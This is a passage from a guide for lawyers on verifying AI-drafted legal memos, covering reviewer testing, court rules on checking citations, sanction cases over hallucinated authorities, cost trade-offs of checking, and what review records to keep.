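A firm can test its own reviewers by adding known errors to a copy of an old memo and counting how many the reviewers find. The results would replace the numbers assumed in the worked example. The errors should include misdescribed cases and deleted exceptions as well as invented citations. A combined score would hide differences in how often reviewers catch each type, just as an average across Beck and colleagues' tables would have hidden the gap between 82% and 31%.

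Planting errors in a memo before review gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewer misses. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and three real ones, the catch rate is about 60%, which implies five real errors in all and two still in the memo. With only ten planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 26% to 88%, so the total could be anywhere from three to eleven. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. A firm should pool results from many memos before drawing conclusions about any one reviewer.

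There seems to be no experiment on whether such tests make people more careful in legal work. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' trial didn't work, which suggests that lack of effort may not be the problem. A reviewer who doesn't know that a case is about a different rule won't find out by trying harder, but a firm can use low scores on misdescribed cases to identify who needs training or a different assignment. The test copy must stay separate from live work so that no planted error reaches a court.

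The same tests can correct a reviewer's expectations of the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible way to reduce automation bias, and a failure profile helps them do so for a particular tool.

### Specialist review

A specialist is best placed to find the errors that the two ordinary checks miss. Someone who practises in the area may recognise that a case does not stand for what the memo claims, or that the memo ignores an amendment everyone in the field knows. The evidence for this is indirect and consists of the medical research on non-specialists, the low catch rate for errors that took knowledge of the rules to spot, and Schwarcz's untested prediction that senior lawyers will judge AI output better than junior ones.

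*Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* advises that reviewers should not be learning anything new from the text they review, because the model may persuade them of it. By that standard, a generalist can check that a memo's cases exist and that its quotations match their sources, but should not be the only person to decide whether the memo covers an unfamiliar area of law completely.

Specialists can be out of date or in a hurry, and the medical experts who changed right answers to wrong ones were specialists. Their time is also expensive, so a firm may prefer to ask a narrow question instead of sending the whole memo. For the Indian dispute, the lawyer could ask a property specialist which statutes and recent changes govern a buyer's claim to land under a contract made in 2021. If the specialist answered before seeing the memo, the draft couldn't influence the answer, which would probably begin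 with the 2018 amendment.

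## Deciding whether to rely on the analysis

Once the reviewers have finished, the lawyer has a corrected memo, a table of checked propositions and some remaining doubt, and must decide whether to act on the memo. For a court filing, professional rules require the lawyer who signs to have read every authority the filing cites. Beyond that minimum, how much checking is enough depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

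### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. As Williams explains, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output, but the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier tests, such as a failure profile, give a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

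Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to anyone who signs or files a document in a US federal trial court. They certify that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in Crushendo's *Rule 11*), they believe its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it.

Courts have since made clear that a reasonable inquiry includes reading the cases. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) quotes a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation that the lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The lawyers refused to say whether they had used AI, so the judges made no finding that they had. One brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* to argue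 that people without lawyers are exempt from a particular sanction. The reference was wrong, but a decision with that name exists, and the court in that case upheld the sanction.

The Ninth Circuit explained in *LNU v. Blanche* that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a bad brief, not by using AI to research or draft it. The court rejected the two lawyers' excuses that their firm banned AI, that its brief writers had to check their own citations, and that the disputed points were minor. One misattributed quotation came from another real case, but the court still faulted the lawyers because finding and citing the right case was their job. So a reviewer who confirms that a proposition is true still has to replace a source that doesn't support it.

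Formal Opinion 512 can be reconciled with these rulings. It lets the amount of checking vary, but it covers everything a lawyer does with AI, including summaries and internal notes that no judge will see. For a filing, the lawyer has to read every cited authority, and good test results can't replace that reading. They can only justify cutting additional work, such as a second review.

Some judges also require lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-generated content. According to The National Law Review, the most common rule among judges in Manhattan's civil trial court requires lawyers to state either that they used no AI or that they reviewed the AI-generated content for accuracy. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that John Cronan, a federal judge in New York, requires anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing to state whether they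 personally reviewed its authorities and facts. Justice Peter Weinmann, a state judge, wants lawyers to name the program and identify the passages it produced.

New York also has a statewide rule, Part 161, which took effect on June 1, 2026. The rule appears to require every lawyer who uses AI to review the filing carefully, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). Williams describes the text more narrowly, as a model rule that each judge may adopt, so a lawyer needs to check the judge's own rules. The model rule is mainly about "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A lawyer could leave all of that out and still misdescribe a real case, which the ordinary duty not to mislead a court already forbids.

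Courts outside the United States also expect lawyers to read what they cite. In *RSR Road Surface Recycling*, the Ontario judge refused to rely on a written argument whose author had confirmed that the cases he cited existed but had not read them.

### Three reviews that failed

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* was a trademark dispute in a federal court in New York. The defendant's lawyer found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Judge Katherine Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases did not exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

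Three rounds of review would be thorough if each round missed different errors. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 without search caught 58% of citation errors. Three independent rounds at that rate would miss about 7%, so for 14 invented cases to remain, the first draft would have needed about 190, more than three times the number of cases the brief cited. The rounds must have caught a much smaller share of errors, missed the same ones, or added new ones.

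Checking with different companies' models may not help either. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the source of the "read and verified" rule, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then checked it with Claude, Gemini and Grok. The court found that 21 of the brief's 23 case quotations were invented. Steptoe attributes the failure to the lack of source text, and recommends making the model retrieve every cited source in full and compare the brief with it. That should catch more errors, though the Princeton agents could retrieve opinions and still missed many.

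The *Flycatcher* lawyer kept submitting false citations after the court challenged him. One was in his response to the judge's order, and another was in a reply brief he proposed while the matter was pending. In February 2026 Judge Failla entered default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations. She found that he had acted in bad faith because he either knew his cases were unsound or had avoided finding out. Even if she had believed his whole explanation, he would still have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read.

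In a Louisiana personal injury case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft motion. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026). Once a model has rewritten a document, every citation and quotation in it needs checking again, because the earlier check covered only the old text.

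The Illinois case, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, involved a firm of about 440 lawyers. A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer told the court that he had not seen checking the cases as part of his final review. Nobody opened the cited cases, even though the firm's policy required anyone using AI to review its output meticulously and several of the firm's lawyers, including this partner, had published warnings about unverified AI.

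The lead lawyer argued that only one of the brief's 58 cases was false. The other side then identified 14 places where a cited case did not support the brief's claim, and also found AI errors in two earlier filings. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and one attorney $10,000, according to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*. The judge considered the lawyers' worst misconduct to be what they did after they had had time to find and disclose all the errors.

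In a Kansas case reported in Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, one lawyer wrote briefs with ChatGPT and three others signed AI-assisted documents without checking them. The judge fined all four. California's courts treat verification as a personal duty that a lawyer can't delegate. An appeals court there repeated this position in July, according to Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026).

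### Whether checking uses up the time saved

If lawyers have to read everything themselves, AI may save them little time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the greater the need to verify its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. His reasons are that AI systems are opaque and have no dependable connection to reality, and that lawyers have overriding duties to be honest and not to mislead the court. He argues from what lawyers ought to do and does not measure how long they take.

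*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that verification has always been part of a lawyer's job. Lawyers already check juniors' memos and experts' reports, it argues, and editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no timing data, relies on dated hallucination studies, and judges AI largely by general chatbots that nobody should use for legal research. It adds that humans make mistakes too, and that many litigators do not read the cases they rely on.

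A reader with over 30 years in practice disputed this point by point in the comments. Looking for a case that does not exist can take a long time, and a lawyer who finds cases through textbooks and citators rarely has to do it. The reader also pointed out that the reviewer has to check what the AI included and look for what it left out.

The Slaw critique is right that the time saved is a factual question, but it offers no measurements of legal research either. Its remark about litigators also weakens its case. Lawyers who research by hand and read each case as they go have done much of the verification by the time they finish the memo, while lawyers who start with an AI draft have to do that reading afterwards. A fair comparison therefore counts the reading time for both. If the lawyers who researched by hand skipped the reading, AI with proper checking will look slow, but only because the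 manual work fell short of what courts require.

People do make mistakes too. Even the Ninth Circuit's order in *LNU v. Blanche*, which warns lawyers about subtle inaccuracies, swaps two hallucination rates. It gives 17% for Westlaw's tool and 33% for Lexis's, but Magesh and colleagues reported 33% for Westlaw's and 17% for Lexis's. A comparison of AI and manual work therefore needs an error rate for both.

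### A break-even example

Suppose a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour takes six hours to research and write a memo without AI, with a 3% chance of a serious error in the finished version. With AI, drafting and checking together take 3.5 hours, but the chance of a serious error is 5%. These numbers are assumptions.

If a serious error costs *L* dollars, the expected cost of each method is:

By hand: 6 × $300 + 0.03*L* = $1,800 + 0.03*L*

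With AI: 3.5 × $300 + 0.05*L* = $1,050 + 0.05*L*

Using AI saves $750 of time but adds two percentage points to the risk of a serious error. It is therefore cheaper only if a serious error costs less than $37,500 ($750 / 0.02).

The example can support either side of the dispute, depending on what it assumes about checking. If slow checking brings the total time with AI to 5.5 hours, the saving falls to $150 and the break-even cost of an error falls to $7,500, which is close to Yuvaraj's view that the net value is negligible. If careful checking lowers the AI error rate to 3% without adding time, using AI is cheaper whatever an error costs, which is consistent with the Slaw critique.

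Lawyers can also choose how much to check. Suppose another hour of checking, for a total of 4.5 hours, cuts the chance of a serious error from 5% to 3.5%. The expected costs would be:

| Cost of a serious error | By hand | AI, ordinary checking | AI, extra hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,100 | $1,550 | $1,700 |
| $50,000 | $3,300 | $3,550 | $3,100 |
| $150,000 | $6,300 | $8,550 | $6,600 |

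Ordinary checking is cheapest when an error would cost less than $20,000. An extra hour of checking is cheapest between $20,000 and $90,000, and manual work is cheapest above that. But if the extra hour cut the error rate to 3%, AI with extra checking would cost less than manual work no matter how much an error would cost.

An estimate of the harm from an error should include the client's loss. A firm that counted only its own fines and refunds would check too little, because much of the harm falls on the client. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer paid more than $37,500, and his client lost the case.

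Few firms could measure these error rates well enough to trust the result. A firm would need about 1,500 memos produced each way to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 5% at the usual level of statistical significance. Small changes in the rates also have a large effect on the break-even point, which doubles to $75,000 if the AI error rate is 4% instead of 5% and halves to $18,750 if it is 7%. A lawyer can use the calculation to see which assumption the choice depends on, but shouldn't treat $37,500 as a threshold.

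A lawyer must still read the authorities in a filing, whatever the calculation shows. If the 3.5 hours leave no time for that, the lawyer can't use this method for court work, even if an error would do little harm.

### A decision rule

1. Set the depth of review by what an error would cost and which errors the system tends to make.
2. If the errors found suggest that there are more, discard the draft and start again.
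3. Rely only on propositions that someone has checked, and see whether the conclusion follows from those alone.
4. Say what remains uncertain.

The stakes depend on how the lawyer will use the memo:

| Use | Review |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to research next | Reasonableness check; read the sources behind the main points |
| Advising a client | Both checks in full, including the search for later and contrary law |
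| Filing in court | All of the above; the signer reads every authority; a second reviewer or specialist if the loss could be large |

The failure profile shows where to spend the time within each level. According to Williams, how much a failure matters depends on how often it happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. The expected loss from each type of failure is its frequency times its severity times the chance that review misses it.

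Suppose half of a system's memos contain an invented citation, a tenth omit a controlling authority, and either error would cost $50,000. At the catch rates assumed in the earlier example of surviving errors, the two checks together miss 0.9% of invented citations and 42% of omissions. The expected loss per memo is $225 for invented citations and $2,100 for omissions. Another hour of looking up citations, at $300, would cost more than it could save. An hour of searching for missing law, at the same rate, would save $1,050 if it halved the omissions that get through.

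Williams would object to making each firm gather this evidence. He argues that legal institutions are leaving the evaluation of AI to those least able to do it, such as legal aid offices, and that computing researchers should supply shared benchmarks. Until those benchmarks exist, a small office without a profile can assume that its system makes every type of error and do the full correctness check.

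#### When to start again

A wrong page number is usually a slip that the reviewer can correct. An invented case or quotation, a reversed holding, or a fact not in the record suggests that the model wrote without a source, and it may have done so elsewhere.

Finding even a few errors can sharply raise the chance that a draft is bad. Suppose nine drafts in ten are mostly sound, with 1% of their citations wrong, and the tenth is bad, with 20% wrong. (In *Flycatcher*, 23% of the cases did not exist.) If a reviewer checks five citations and finds one wrong, the chance that the draft is bad rises from 10% to about 49%. If two of the five are wrong, it rises to 96%, and correcting those two would leave a draft that probably contains many more errors.

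To start again, the reviewer either asks the original question in a new chat, without the old draft, or researches it by hand. They can still use any judgments and documents they have read, but not what the model wrote about them. If the second draft has the same kind of fault, the system is probably unsuitable for the task.

Asking for replacement citations is a poor solution, because each replacement needs the same checks as any other citation. After the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* found that two of their cases did not exist, they offered real cases with similar names, *Udo* for "Eduardo" and *Lai* for "Lay". The court read both and found that neither supported the lawyers' points.

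If the errors are discovered after filing, the lawyer has to tell the court and the other side immediately, describe what was wrong, and explain how it happened. The Ninth Circuit judges said they might have imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had done this in their first correction. Instead the lawyers blamed typing errors, and the judges suspended both for six months and fined each $2,500.

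#### What the memo can still support

Before relying on the memo, the reviewer removes every proposition that nobody has confirmed and reads what is left. If the conclusion no longer follows, the reviewer must support the missing step or weaken the conclusion. Suppose the reviewer of the Indian memo had confirmed the bank's current loan but not when the bank first approved it. The buyer needs to have been able to pay all along, so the reviewer could conclude only that the court must order the sale *if* he was.

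Unconfirmed background remarks should also be cut. They add nothing to the argument, and in *LNU v. Blanche* the judges held lawyers responsible for citations on minor points as well as decisive ones. The same applies to attached documents. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes *Ledoux v. Outliers*, in which a lawyer submitted filings with dozens of apparently hallucinated citations and two expert reports with similar errors.

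#### What to tell the reader

A client can't act on a general warning that AI helped write the memo and may have made mistakes. Naming the uncertain point and explaining how it would affect the outcome is more useful. The buyer's lawyer could write that the seller may still dispute the buyer's readiness, and that the buyer would lose his right to the order if the court agreed with the seller. The lawyer could add that a search of two named databases on a given date found no decision refusing such an order for hardship under the new law. The client would then know the limits of the search, and the lawyer would not be claiming that no such decision exists.

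### The record to keep

A review record lets someone who was not there see what the reviewer checked and why the firm relied on the memo. The National Law Review recommends keeping a record of verification whenever lawyers use AI for drafting or research. For the Indian memo, it might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the court order the seller to complete the sale? |
| System | Chatbot A, version 4.2, search switched off; used 1 October 2026 |
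| Prompts | Saved in full, with the facts the lawyer supplied |
| Sources read | Judgments A, B and C; the Specific Relief Act as amended; *Annamalai*; the contract, letters, bank documents and affidavit |
| Reviewers | Associate (reasoning, sources and facts), 2 October; partner (current law), 5 October |
| Corrections | Added the readiness paragraph; removed the rules on discretion and hardship; added the word "always", the statutory exceptions and the time limit |
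| Still uncertain | Whether the seller will dispute the buyer's readiness |
| Decision | Rely on the corrected memo to advise the buyer; before any filing, the signer reads every authority |

A colleague can use the AI tool's version to check whether an old profile of its failures still applies. The prompts let the colleague see whether the lawyer supplied a wrong fact or asked for only one side of the argument, and the dates let them identify later judgments the reviewer could not have seen. The proposition table belongs with the record.

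Courts have asked for much of this information. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyers to supply copies of every authority with the quoted passages highlighted. They also had to say who wrote the briefs, whether they used AI, and how they checked the citations. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the judges ordered everyone at the firm to state in each filing for two years whether they had used AI and which tool. The signer must also certify that they personally reviewed the filing. A firm that kept good records could answer such questions in an hour, but one without them would have to reconstruct events from memory and could give the judge an inaccurate explanation.

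The *Whiting* lawyers objected that the answers were confidential. Bush wrote that a court can't normally demand a lawyer's notes, earlier drafts or legal advice, but that asking whether and how someone checked the citations does not require disclosing any of these. It is therefore sensible to keep the list of sources and checks separate from the prompts, which may reveal the lawyer's strategy.

A completed form does not prove that anyone read the sources. Williams criticises legal institutions for relying on checklists and approval steps where they lack evidence, and a column of ticks would deserve the same criticism. A short note of what each source says is better evidence. A note such as "Para. 22: order refused because the seller would lose his home" is harder to write without opening the judgment than "verified", and a colleague can test the record by looking up a few entries at random.

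The corrections are also useful after the matter ends. If several months of records show that a system repeatedly states repealed law as current but rarely misquotes, the firm can add this to the failure profile and spend more time checking whether the law is current and less time checking quotations. The profile is then based on real work as well as test questions, although it still omits any errors the reviewers missed.
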